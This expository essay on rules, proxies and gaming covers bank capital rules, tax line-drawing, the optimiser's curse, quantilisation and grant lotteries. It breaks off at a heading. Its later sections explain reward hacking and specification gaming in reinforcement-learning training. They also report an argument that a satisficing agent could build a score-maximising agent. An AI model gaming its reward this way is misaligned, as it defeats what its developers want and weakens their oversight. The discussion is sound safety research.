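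The incentive to discriminate can also reverse. When only advantaged applicants fake, those with good grades and apparently strong essays average 90 in quality, while disadvantaged applicants with the same record all have a quality of 100. A college that cares only about quality would admit the ten disadvantaged applicants first. Its students would average 92 in quality, and 20 per cent would be disadvantaged.

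Kleinberg and Mullainathan's objection to dropping a criterion therefore still applies in full when nobody can fake the criterion. The objection is weaker when people can fake the criterion easily, and a designer can then often reduce its weight instead of dropping it. To choose between the two, the designer needs to know both which applicants can fake the criterion and how easily.

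## Detailed and simple rules in bank regulation and tax law

Bank regulators began with a rule with only a few categories, replaced it with one that relied on thousands of estimates, and then added simple limits. Each change altered how banks could game the rules.

### Basel I and the loans inside a category

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, mostly from depositors, and partly with shareholders' money, which regulators call capital. Shareholders bear losses first, so a bank with more capital is safer. Governments require a minimum amount of capital because deposit insurance and possible bailouts otherwise let shareholders keep the gains from a gamble and leave much of the loss to others.

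In 1988 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed a common minimum, now known as Basel I. Each asset has a risk weight, and a bank's capital must be at least 8 per cent of the weighted total:

required capital = 8% × (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …),

where A is the value of each asset and w is its weight. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, note that the agreement was 30 pages long, had only five weights, and let banks work out their requirement with pad and pen. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100 per cent, however risky the company was.

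Suppose a bank can make one of two £100 company loans. Either loan requires £8 of capital, and insured depositors, who for simplicity earn no interest, provide the remaining £92.

| | Safe loan | Risky loan |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment | £104 for certain | £110 nine times in ten, otherwise £40 |
| Average repayment | £104 | £103 |
| Shareholders' average profit | £4 | £8.20 |
| Deposit insurer's average loss | £0 | £5.20 |

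The risky loan is worth less overall, but shareholders prefer it because they can lose only their £8. A finer rule could require £20 of capital for the risky loan. Shareholders would then make an average of £7 on it, or 35p per pound of capital, compared with 50p for the safe loan. A bank short of capital would therefore choose the safe loan.

Under Basel I, banks had no reason to misdescribe a company's risk, because the description didn't affect how much capital they had to hold. They could still lend to riskier companies, much as clinics paid a merged rate could choose patients who cost less to treat. Critics soon pointed this out, and the Basel Committee responded with a much more detailed rule.

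### Basel II and the banks' own models

Under Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, banks could keep using fixed risk weights or apply to use their own models. A bank with an approved model estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns this into a risk weight. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, calculate that with a default probability of 0.38 per cent, a bank must hold €5.19 of capital against an unsecured loan of €100, instead of the €8 that fixed weights require. With a probability of 0.54 per cent, it must hold €6.09. A bank can therefore hold less capital against a loan it already wants to make by reporting a lower probability. Supervisors have to approve the models, but many banks run more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

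Behn and colleagues tested whether German banks underreported risk in this way. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, only 45 of the largest adopted the models. These banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. From 2008 to 2012, a single bank therefore reported default probabilities both for loans whose capital requirements depended on its estimates and for loans whose requirements did not. The researchers could also compare different banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. These should have been similar, since a company that defaults on one loan generally counts as in default on all of them.

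| Loans of the 45 banks | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| Weights from the bank's model | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |

For the same company in the same year, banks' risk estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected capital requirements. Banks also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the real risk. The evidence on interest is weaker than the rest, because Behn and colleagues had to infer rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only about 11,800 of nearly 300,000 yearly loan records.

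The underreporting was greatest where it saved the most capital. The formula is steepest at low probabilities, so a small reduction there lowers required capital a lot. Among the quarter of model-based loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06 per cent would default, and 0.53 per cent did. Among the quarter with the highest estimates, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the predicted one. Honest mistakes would explain part of this pattern, because the loans with the lowest estimates include those whose risk a bank accidentally underestimated. But honest mistakes should also have made the highest estimates too high, and those were also too low. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

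Banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing borrowers when they switched systems, a change that supervisors would probably have noticed. But they underestimated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers.

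Over-selection could produce similar errors without gaming. A bank is most likely to win a company's business when its model rates the company as safer than rivals' models do, so the winning bank's estimate of risk will tend to be too low. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but a bank that honestly misjudged its borrowers as safe would have had little reason to charge them higher interest.

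The models contained useful information. Those that determined capital were slightly better than those still awaiting approval at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. The finer rule could therefore rank loans fairly well and still set the overall level of capital too low.

### Underreported trading risk

Banks also use models to set the capital they hold against the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. The requirement depends on "value at risk", a figure that the bank's losses should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often losses at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe exceeded the banks' own figures between 2002 and 2013. If a bank reports accurately, taking more risk should raise its figure but not how often its losses exceed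 it, so this count separates underreporting from risk-taking.

With about 63 trading days in a quarter, accurate models would produce 0.63 excess losses per quarter. The actual average was 0.54, but it rose from 0.09 before 2007 to 1.52 in the crisis years of 2007 to 2009. Sudden changes in markets explain some of this rise. But after allowing for conditions that affected every bank, a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital ratio still led to about 1.2 more excess losses in the next quarter. Banks apparently understated their risk most when they were short of capital.

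Regulators do not penalise a bank for up to four losses a year that exceed its reported risk figures, but a fifth brings closer supervision and can raise its capital requirement. Banks just above this cutoff had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that banks below the cutoff are careful to stay there, while those above it have already suffered much of the penalty. Prolonged turbulence in one bank's markets could produce the same pattern, although the researchers' main result on capital holds when they control for earlier excess losses. Sizova also finds underreporting in a larger dataset.

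### The case for simple rules

Haldane and Madouros, both of the Bank of England, proposed replacing the banks' models with simple weights for broad classes of asset. They also wanted regulators to rely more on the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, with no risk weights. The title of their speech refers to a dog that catches a frisbee without knowing physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant.

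Haldane and Madouros are mainly concerned with prediction, although they also warn that detailed weights give banks almost limitless scope for gaming. A large bank might estimate thousands of parameters for its loans from 20 to 30 years of data, which covers barely one cycle of boom and crisis. With so many parameters and so little data, a model can easily fit the past by luck, as can a rule with too many criteria. In one simulation, they generated artificial asset prices from a known formula. Forecasters who used the correct form of model but had to estimate its parameters needed about 400 years of daily data to do better than forecasters who used a simpler model.

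They also tested which capital ratio before the crisis better predicted which banks would fail, counting large banks that needed government intervention as failures.

| Banks | Failures | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 large banks worldwide | 37 | Predicted failure | Did not |
| About 8,500 insured American banks | 442 | Did not | Predicted failure |

The large banks that failed had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than those that survived. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the opposite result among American banks, most of which were small. Small banks' risks may be easier to model. Alternatively, American regulators already imposed a leverage ratio, which may have encouraged banks to hold riskier assets while still meeting it. The second explanation also weakens the result for large banks. There was no international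 limit on leverage before the crisis, so the ratio may have predicted failure well partly because many of those banks had no reason to game it.

More information did not always help with small banks either. Haldane and Madouros fitted a model with several indicators, including capital, earnings and liquidity, to a sample of American banks and used it to predict failures among the others. When the sample contained 100 banks, the model did worse than assuming every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it beat that assumption but still did worse than a single measure of liquidity.

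Kwak (2012) describes the wider debate as mostly a shouting match between people who think simple rules are harder to game and people who think a complicated world needs complicated rules. *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), De Gregorio's published reply to the speech, endorses its spirit but adds that simple rules are not always possible. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) addresses the more useful question of when simple methods predict better. In later work, Aikman reports that simple methods do better in simulations when data are limited and extreme losses are relatively common, both of which are typical of banking crises.

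Prediction tests can't show how banks would respond to a simpler rule. A leverage ratio treats every asset alike, so a bank subject only to that rule could replace all its safe loans with risky ones without having to hold more capital. Haldane and Madouros accept this objection and suggest giving the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio more equal status.

### A detailed rule with a simple floor

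Basel III, which regulators agreed in stages after the crisis, keeps the models but limits how much capital they can save. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) relate the design to the Tinbergen Rule, an economic principle that each policy objective needs its own tool. The risk-weighted ratio responds to the riskiness of a bank's assets, and the leverage ratio limits their total size. The leverage ratio must be at least 3 per cent. An "output floor" also prevents the total that a bank calculates with its models from falling below 72.5 per cent of what it would be under the standard weights. A bank needs enough capital to meet whichever requirement is highest:

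required capital = max(8% × M, 8% × 72.5% × S, 3% × A),

where M is the bank's assets weighted by its models, S is the same assets with standard weights, and A is total assets. This leaves out additional buffers and treats all capital as the same.

The following table applies the formula to three invented banks with £1,000 of assets each. The first two hold the same company loans, but the second uses a much more optimistic model. The third holds mostly government bonds and safe mortgages.

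| Bank | Average model weight | Average standard weight | Model requirement | Output floor | Leverage requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious company lender | 80% | 100% | **£64** | £58 | £30 |
| Optimistic company lender | 50% | 100% | £40 | **£58** | £30 |
| Holder of bonds and mortgages | 20% | 30% | £16 | £17.40 | **£30** |

The highest requirement for each bank is in bold. With the output floor, the optimistic lender needs only £6 less capital than the cautious one, compared with £24 less without it. Because of the floor, the optimistic lender would gain nothing by reducing its estimates further.

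The combined rule limits both kinds of gaming but does not eliminate them. Once a simple limit binds, a bank can again swap assets for riskier ones in the same broad category without needing more capital. The optimistic lender could do this with some of its loans, as long as its average model weight stayed below 72.5 per cent. The third bank could move about £217 from government bonds with a weight of zero to company loans that its model weights at 80 per cent before its requirement rose above £30.

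The German results suggest that an output floor could raise capital requirements substantially. For the quarter of loans with the lowest estimated default probabilities, the models required €1.90 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending, while actual default rates implied €6.10. A 72.5 per cent floor on those loans alone would require €5.80. But the real floor applies to a bank's total, so a bank that also has many loans with high model weights might not need to add any capital. Basel III also sets an input floor, which is a minimum for each estimated default probability. To match the actual default rate in that quarter of loans, the input floor would have to be about 0.5 per cent, which would require too much capital for loans to borrowers who really are safer.

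The level of a simple limit matters as much as its form. A leverage ratio of 3 per cent lets a bank hold assets worth 33 times its capital. Haldane and Madouros estimate that the largest banks would have needed a ratio above 7 per cent to guard against failure in the crisis. A requirement of about 4 per cent would have given the fewest errors, counting both failures it missed and sound banks it flagged.

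Basel agreements have no legal force until countries write them into their own rules. Behn and colleagues noted in 2021 that major jurisdictions had not yet implemented the output floor and that bank lobbyists were resisting it. American capital rules were still under revision in 2026. On 19 March, the federal banking agencies proposed a package of changes covering banks of all sizes, according to a law firm's article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

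### How precise tax rules help avoiders

Tax law also divides similar cases into categories with very different consequences. Weisbach, in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, observes that disputes in separate areas of tax are all about where to draw a line. Officials must distinguish debt from shares, for example, and employees from independent contractors. Companies can usually deduct interest but not dividends from their taxable profits, so they have a reason to make shares look like debt.

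People can avoid a precise rule by stopping just short of its threshold. For decades, one test in United States accounting rules required a company that leased a machine to record the lease as a debt if the payments were worth at least 90 per cent of the machine's value. A company that wanted to look less indebted could arrange a lease with payments worth 89 per cent. A newer standard, which public companies adopted in 2019, puts almost all leases longer than a year on the balance sheet. This removes most of the advantage of staying below 90 per cent but creates a new threshold at 12 months.

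Exceptions give avoiders more boundaries to exploit. Suppose lawmakers exempt firms with fewer than ten workers from a payroll tax, to help small businesses. A firm with 90 workers can then split into ten companies with nine workers each. Lawmakers can count companies with the same owner as one, but they have to define "the same owner", and may want another exception for investors who hold shares in several unrelated businesses. An avoider needs only one exemption that fits. If each of 20 exemptions had an independent 5 per cent chance of covering a particular scheme, the chance that at least one covered it would be 64 per cent.

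A rule added to close a loophole can also help people who want the opposite treatment. Suppose a new rule treats 50-year loans as shares, to stop companies from deducting the interest. A company with no profits to deduct interest from may prefer its loan to count as shares, if its investors pay less tax on dividends than on interest. It can now get that treatment by making the loan last 50 years.

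Even a simple ban can become complicated. The Volcker rule prohibits American banks from trading for their own profit, but Haldane and Madouros point out that its consultation document was already 298 pages long.

### Broad standards and their cost to honest taxpayers

Lawmakers can respond to avoidance with a broad standard, such as a law that cancels the tax benefit of any arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explains in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that lawmakers decide what a rule means before people act, while a court decides what a standard means afterwards. Under a standard, someone avoiding tax therefore can't be sure of stopping just short of the line, much as an applicant can't aim for a hidden cutoff.

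Suppose a scheme saves £100,000 in tax and costs £20,000 to set up. Under a precise rule that permits it, the avoider gains £80,000 for certain. Under a standard, a court will reject the scheme with probability p, and the avoider will then owe the tax and a penalty of £50,000. The expected gain is

£80,000 − £150,000p,

so the scheme is no longer worthwhile if the chance of rejection is above about 53 per cent. Without the penalty, the chance would have to be above 80 per cent.

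The same uncertainty affects honest taxpayers. Suppose a company wants to reorganise for business reasons and would gain £10,000, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a court will mistake the change for avoidance and impose a bill of £150,000. The expected bill of £15,000 exceeds the gain, so the company abandons a useful change. Under a precise rule, it would have known that the change was safe.

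Tax authorities can reduce this cost by giving answers in advance. *Walking a Fine Line*, an article on how authorities choose between ways of drawing lines, lists four: making general rules, deciding disputes, licensing, and issuing private letter rulings, which tell a taxpayer how the authority will treat a planned transaction. If a ruling cost the company in the example £3,000, it could go ahead and still gain £7,000. But avoiders can ask for rulings too, and a series of answers on slightly different schemes would show them where the line is.

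*Walking a Fine Line* is about which of these methods suits a given situation, and Kaplow's analysis suggests that this depends partly on how often the situation arises. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply. Suppose a rule costs £1 million to write and £100 per case to apply, and a standard costs £200,000 to write and £1,100 per case to apply. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 800 cases. Precise rules therefore suit common transactions such as wages, while standards suit unusual ones, including schemes designed to get around the rules.

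A tax system can use precise rules for ordinary cases and a general standard as a backstop. Like the output floor in banking, the standard limits what people can gain by exploiting the details. However, a taxpayer cannot calculate in advance what a court will decide, as a bank can with its floor. Standards may already be more common than the length of the tax code suggests. Temple Law School's *Tax is Not All Rules* argues that many tax provisions that sound like rules are really standards, and that reading them this way resolves some apparent inconsistencies in how officials apply them.

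### Sliding scales

Lawmakers can use a sliding scale, the tax equivalent of Kolber's dimmer switch, to make the line less important rather than less certain. Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, argue that sliding scales are often practical and could often serve the aims of tax policy better than the sharp lines now in use. Sharp lines are especially common where the tax depends on something other than income, according to an earlier abstract of the article reproduced by Caron (2019) in *Fox & Goldin*.

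Tax rules that depend on how long an investor holds an asset are one example. Suppose the tax on a gain is 40 per cent if the investor sells within a year and 20 per cent after that. On a gain of £10,000, selling one day too early costs £2,000 in extra tax. If the rate instead fell steadily from 40 to 20 per cent over two years, waiting another day would save only about £2.70.

Whether the scale reduces unnecessary waiting depends on how much waiting costs, as with the cutoffs in the earlier examples. Suppose delaying a sale costs the investor £500 a month. Everyone within four months of the anniversary would wait under the sharp line, but nobody would wait under the scale, because a month's delay saves only about £83. If waiting costs only £50 a month, everyone waits under both systems, until the end of the first year under the sharp line and the end of the second under the scale.

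A sliding scale also has to be based on something measurable. Dates of purchase and sale are easy to record and hard to fake, but no single number shows how far a security resembles debt. A court could decide that a security was 60 per cent debt and let the company deduct 60 per cent of the interest. Every company would then have a reason to argue for a higher percentage, since each extra percentage point would add £10,000 to the deduction on £1 million of interest. Under a sharp line, only companies close to it have much to argue about.

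Fennell considers merging categories an underrated remedy. Here, it would mean taxing interest and dividends the same way. Companies would no longer gain by disguising one as the other, but lawmakers would have to give up any policy that depends on treating them differently.

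## Choosing the top scorer on an imperfect proxy

A rule that picks the highest score can go wrong even if nobody games it, because an option can score highly through lucky error as well as real quality. In the opening section, students who scored 80 on a noisy exam had an average quality of only 65. This gap between score and quality grows when a designer compares many options and keeps only the best.

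### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a company estimates the profit from three projects. Each estimate is right on average, but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of £1 million. If the projects are all worth the same, the highest estimate will be £0.85 million too high on average, because the company picks whichever project it overestimated the most. With 30 equally good projects, the highest estimate is about £2 million too high, and with 1,000 it is £3.24 million too high.

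Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. The effect is weaker when the projects' true values differ, because the best project then often has the highest estimate. The next table shows this for three projects with equally spaced true values. Its numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced figures in the original paper that were too low.

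| Gap between neighbouring projects | Chance of choosing the best project | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 33% | £0.85 million |
| £1 million | 73% | £0.54 million |
| £2 million | 92% | £0.21 million |
| £3 million | 98% | £0.07 million |

If all the estimates are equally reliable, the project with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though it will tend to return less than estimated. The curse does damage when the company can also choose to do nothing. If each of the three projects would lose £0.5 million, at least one estimate will be positive about two-thirds of the time, so a company that backs any project with a positive estimate will usually lose money.

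It also does damage when some estimates are less reliable than others, since the least reliable ones produce the most extreme values. Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what is typical for such projects, and moving unreliable estimates further. Suppose that projects are worth £0 on average, with a variance of 1 (in millions of pounds, squared). The adjusted value is then

estimate × 1/(1 + error variance).

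A project with an estimate of £3 million and an error variance of 2 is really worth £1 million on average. One with an estimate of £2 million and an error variance of 0.25 is worth £1.6 million on average, so the company should prefer it. This correction uses more detail than the raw ranking, and the company has to know how large the errors usually are.

### Thin-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The correction above assumes normal errors, which are thin-tailed, so very large ones are extremely rare. Other errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential decay, and very large ones occasionally occur.

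If true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a high score is good evidence of high value. A true value of 3 is about 90 times rarer than a true value of 0. But an error of 3 is so much more common than an error of 6 that an option scoring 6 is about 8,100 times more likely to have a true value of 3 than of 0.

Now suppose the likelihood of a large error x is proportional to 1/x³. Among options that score 200, a true value of 3 is still 86 times rarer than a true value of 0. An error of 197 is only slightly more likely than an error of 200, so the score provides almost no information about the option's value.

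*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both results in general for errors that are independent of true value. The paper is mainly about training against a learned reward, but these proofs apply to any rule that accepts options scoring above a cutoff. If the errors have thin enough tails and true values have no upper limit, the average value of the accepted options rises without limit as the cutoff rises. If the errors have heavy tails and true values have much thinner ones, the average eventually falls back to that of an option chosen at random.

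Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real proxies often violate it. In their example, true values are standard normal, but only options with true values between −1 and 1 have any error. That error is thin-tailed and averages zero, yet an extremely high score almost always belongs to one of these options. The average true value of the accepted options never rises above 1, however high the cutoff.

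### Choosing one of 1,000 options

An invented example shows what coarse selection gains and loses. A designer has 1,000 options whose true values come from a standard normal distribution. The designer can either take the top scorer or pick at random from some top fraction. The random pick is coarse because it treats every option in that fraction alike.

The table gives the average true value of the chosen option under three proxies. The first is perfect. The second adds an independent, standard normal error to every score. The third is perfect for 990 options but gives the other ten, chosen at random, a spurious bonus that averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10.

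| Proxy | Top scorer | Random from top 1% | Random from top 5% | Random from top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3.24 | 2.65 | 2.06 | 1.75 |
| Normal errors | 2.29 | 1.87 | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| Ten huge errors | 0.15 | 0 | 1.72 | 1.62 |

With a perfect proxy, choosing from the top tenth instead of taking the top scorer loses nearly half of the value. Normally distributed errors reduce the value of each choice by the same proportion, so taking the top scorer remains better however large the errors are, and such noise is no reason to select more coarsely.

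With the ten huge errors, a random pick from the top tenth now does better than the top scorer. The top scorer is always one of the ten options with these errors, and has a score of about 115 and an average true value close to zero. A random pick from the top tenth has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding those options, and loses less than a tenth of the value it would have had under a perfect proxy. The errors are not heavy-tailed, because an error of 1,000 is practically impossible, but among 1,000 options they have much the same effect as heavy-tailed errors.

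Coarse selection works here only if the group being picked from is large compared with the number of huge errors. The top 1 per cent consists entirely of the ten bad options, so picking from it is no better than picking at random from the whole list. If 100 options had the bonus, the top tenth would be just as bad.

A designer who can spot the errors does better to reject them than to use either method. If ten scores are around 100 and all the others are below 5, for example, the designer can reject those ten without a lottery. Random choice is useful when errors are hard to tell apart from real excellence, as when some options could truly be exceptional.

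Harder selection can also lower true value even when the proxy has no noise or rare errors. Manheim and Garrabrant describe proxies fitted to ordinary cases, such as a straight line drawn through a curved relationship. Suppose an option that scores s has a true value of s − s²/4, which is close to s for small scores but peaks at a score of 2. Among 1,000 options with standard normal scores, the top scorer has an average true value of 0.58, while a random pick from the top tenth averages 0.94. A designer who knew about the curve would choose an option that scores about 2.

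### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor formalised the idea of choosing at random from a top fraction as a method called quantilisation. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, describes it as a safer alternative to maximising for software agents. The method needs a baseline, a way of choosing that the designer already trusts, such as copying what people usually do. It ranks the baseline's choices by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from these at random, in proportion to how often the baseline would choose them.

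The method can make any choice at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. Let D(a) be the probability that the baseline chooses option a, Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser does, and c(a) a hidden cost that the proxy ignores. If the cost is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × the baseline's expected cost.

The expected hidden harm from a random choice in the top tenth is therefore at most ten times the baseline's, whatever the proxy leaves out.

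In the example with 1,000 options, the baseline is a random pick from the whole list, and the hidden cost is the spurious bonus, which averages 1 per option. The bonus averages 10 in the top tenth and 100 in the top 1 per cent. These are the highest averages the guarantee allows, because the whole bonus falls on options in the top 1 per cent.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out Taylor's proof that a designer cannot get a better guarantee without more information about the hidden cost. If a rule makes one option much more likely than the baseline does, all of the hidden cost might come from that option. If the rule chooses an option the baseline never would, the possible cost has no limit, because the baseline's good record is no evidence about that option.

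*Explained simply quantilizers*, an online explainer, suggests a simpler approximation in which the designer draws a few options from the baseline and takes the best. In the example with huge errors, the best of ten random draws averages 1.39, compared with 1.62 from the top tenth, but the designer scores only ten options instead of 1,000.

### Why the baseline matters

The guarantee limits expected cost only to a multiple of the baseline's, so it offers little protection if the baseline is dangerous. Suppose the usual way of choosing causes a £1 million accident once in 1,000 choices, an expected cost of £1,000 per choice. The guarantee for the top 1 per cent then allows 100 times as much, or £100,000 per choice. A safer baseline would lower this limit, but a very cautious one might contain few good options to choose from.

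The limit also weakens over a sequence of choices. If someone makes ten choices, each from the top tenth, a particular sequence can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the baseline. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. Suppose the proxy omits a benefit of 1 in nine-tenths of the baseline's choices and a harm of 9 in the top-scoring tenth. These cancel out, so the baseline looks harmless on average, but a quantiliser that picks from the top tenth does 9 in harm every time. Quantilisation gives the best guarantee when options may be much worse than the proxy indicates but cannot be much better. If they may be much better, either copying the baseline or maximising the proxy gives a better guarantee.

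Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks, with human demonstrations as the baseline. In one, a hopping robot was meant to stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. An agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks. They did substantially better than imitating the demonstrations only on the hopping task, when q was 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game, so the experiments give little direct support for the guarantee. Carey used only five runs for each setting, and the systems only approximated the quantilisers in the theory.

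### Accepting anything good enough

Another coarse rule, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, is to accept any option whose score is above a threshold. The rule treats all acceptable options as tied, so its safety depends on how the chooser picks among them.

In the example with huge errors, suppose that a score of 2 is good enough. About 33 options reach it, including the ten with a spurious bonus. A random choice from these has an average true value of about 1.6, but choosing the one with the highest score gives an average of 0.15, the same as with no threshold. Taking the first acceptable option on the list is as good as a random choice if the list is in random order, but is worthless if the ten with the bonus come first.

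MIRI's announcement mentions a similar objection to satisficing in software agents. An agent that has to reach a threshold score could build another agent that maximises the score, since this is an effective way to reach the threshold. A quantiliser would rarely do so unless its baseline often did.

Setting the threshold too high also removes the protection, even when the tie-break is random. At a threshold of 3, only one or two sound options qualify alongside the ten bad ones, and the average value falls to about 0.36. At 5, almost all the qualifying options are bad. Kwa and colleagues note that their result on heavy-tailed errors can apply to a satisficer that chooses at random, so random choice alone does not protect a designer who requires an extreme score.

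A threshold that only a few options reach is almost as selective as picking the top scorer, so a designer who uses a threshold has to check how many options reach it. Quantilisation avoids this problem by fixing the share of the baseline that it accepts.

### Partial lotteries for research grants

Some research funders choose by lottery among the applications that meet a quality threshold. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000 this way since 2022. Its Fellows assess whether each application meets the threshold. According to SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age*, funders in New Zealand, Germany and Austria have also used lotteries, and the Swiss National Science Foundation has used them to break ties.

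The main argument for these lotteries is that they save time, which has little to do with extreme errors. Swain (2022), in *The British Academy is trialling a new, fairer method*, writes that academics struggle to find time to apply for grants and assessors struggle to find time to judge the applications. Under a lottery, assessors don't have to rank applications that are all good enough, and applicants gain nothing by polishing an application that is already safely above the threshold.

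A lottery among applications that meet a threshold is less accurate than funding the top scorers. Suppose that 60 per cent of applications meet the threshold and the funder can pay for 20 per cent. If reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the true quality of the projects, and both are normally distributed, the top scorers' average quality is 1.12 standard deviations above that of all applications, compared with 0.52 for projects chosen by lottery. If the correlation is only 0.3, the figures are 0.42 and 0.19, so the lottery loses much less. It still never does better than the ranking on average, because normally distributed errors have thin tails, so it has to make up for the loss by saving effort or reducing bias.

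Like the random cutoffs discussed earlier, a lottery weakens the incentive to game. With these numbers, an applicant who just reaches the threshold gets a one in three chance of a £10,000 grant instead of a guaranteed one. However, more of the good applicants get nothing.

The clearest effect of the British Academy's trial so far has been a rise in applications. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that they rose by about 70 per cent, from roughly 600 to over 1,100 in the latest round, and that around 60 per cent of applicants passed the threshold in each round. With 70 per cent more applications, the work on each must fall by more than 41 per cent for applicants or assessors to save time overall. The director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps to fund the grants, says the trial has reduced the burden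 on reviewers, but the announcement gives no figures for hours spent.

The mix of applicants and winners has also changed. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13 per cent of applications before the trial and 19 per cent afterwards, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 per cent. Black or Black British researchers' share of applications rose from 3 to 4 per cent, and their share of awards rose from 2 to 3 per cent.

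Most of the change seems to come from who applied, although the British Academy argues that a lottery leaves less room for reviewers' biases. Even if Asian researchers' success rate relative to other applicants had stayed the same, their larger share of applications would have raised their share of awards to about 16 per cent. Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding* reports a similar result from Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, who analysed earlier rounds and found that random allocation would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography.

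The lottery may have encouraged more people to apply, but comparing the years before and after its introduction cannot separate its effect from other changes over the same period. According to the head of the British Academy, rejected applicants have been more accepting of the result (Times Higher Education, *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025).

None of these figures measures the research the grants funded. Each grant lasts up to two years, so the British Academy decided that its three-year trial was too short to judge the results and extended it to 2028.

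## Pass/fail and graded rewards in training AI systems

Developers use reinforcement learning to train AI systems by trial and error. The system produces many outputs, such as answers to a question, and a person or program gives each one a score called a reward. The training procedure then makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. Because the reward is a proxy for what the developers want, training can raise the reward while making the system worse. Researchers call this reward hacking.

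### When raising a proxy cannot do harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies, which are ways for a system to choose what to do. Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and P(π) its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if some switch from π to another policy π′ gives

P(π′) > P(π) but J(π′) < J(π).

A proxy is unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. A simplification is an unhackable proxy that turns some strict preferences into ties and keeps all existing ties.

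Suppose a system can follow one of three policies, and a pass/fail proxy accepts only the best.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

This proxy is a simplification. It gives B and C the same value, but switching between the three policies never raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Now suppose the system can also choose at random, as language models usually do when they write an answer. Switching from B to following A half the time and C half the time raises the average proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the average true reward from 6 to 5. Pass/fail scoring therefore favours a chance of an excellent answer over a reliably good one.

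Giving B partial credit solves this only if the credit is exactly 0.6. At 0.4, the even mixture still scores higher than B. At 0.8, B scores higher than a mixture that follows A 70 per cent of the time, even though that mixture's true reward is 7. At 0.6, the proxy ranks every mixture exactly as the true reward does, so it is no longer coarse.

Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. If a system can vary its probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. The result still holds if the system is limited to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. But if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, there are gaps between them, so a designer can sometimes adjust the proxy until two policies tie without reversing the order of any others.

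Ignoring detail can be unsafe even with a finite list. Skalse and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose proxy counts clean rooms. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the count is a simplification. If the kitchen is worth 3, the count is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen.

The definition of hackability is strict. A proxy counts as hackable if a single change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, even if training would never find that change. The theorem also rules out every fine-grained proxy that ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, so it gives no reason to prefer fine rewards to coarse ones. Measuring how much harm each kind does requires experiments.

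### Learned scores

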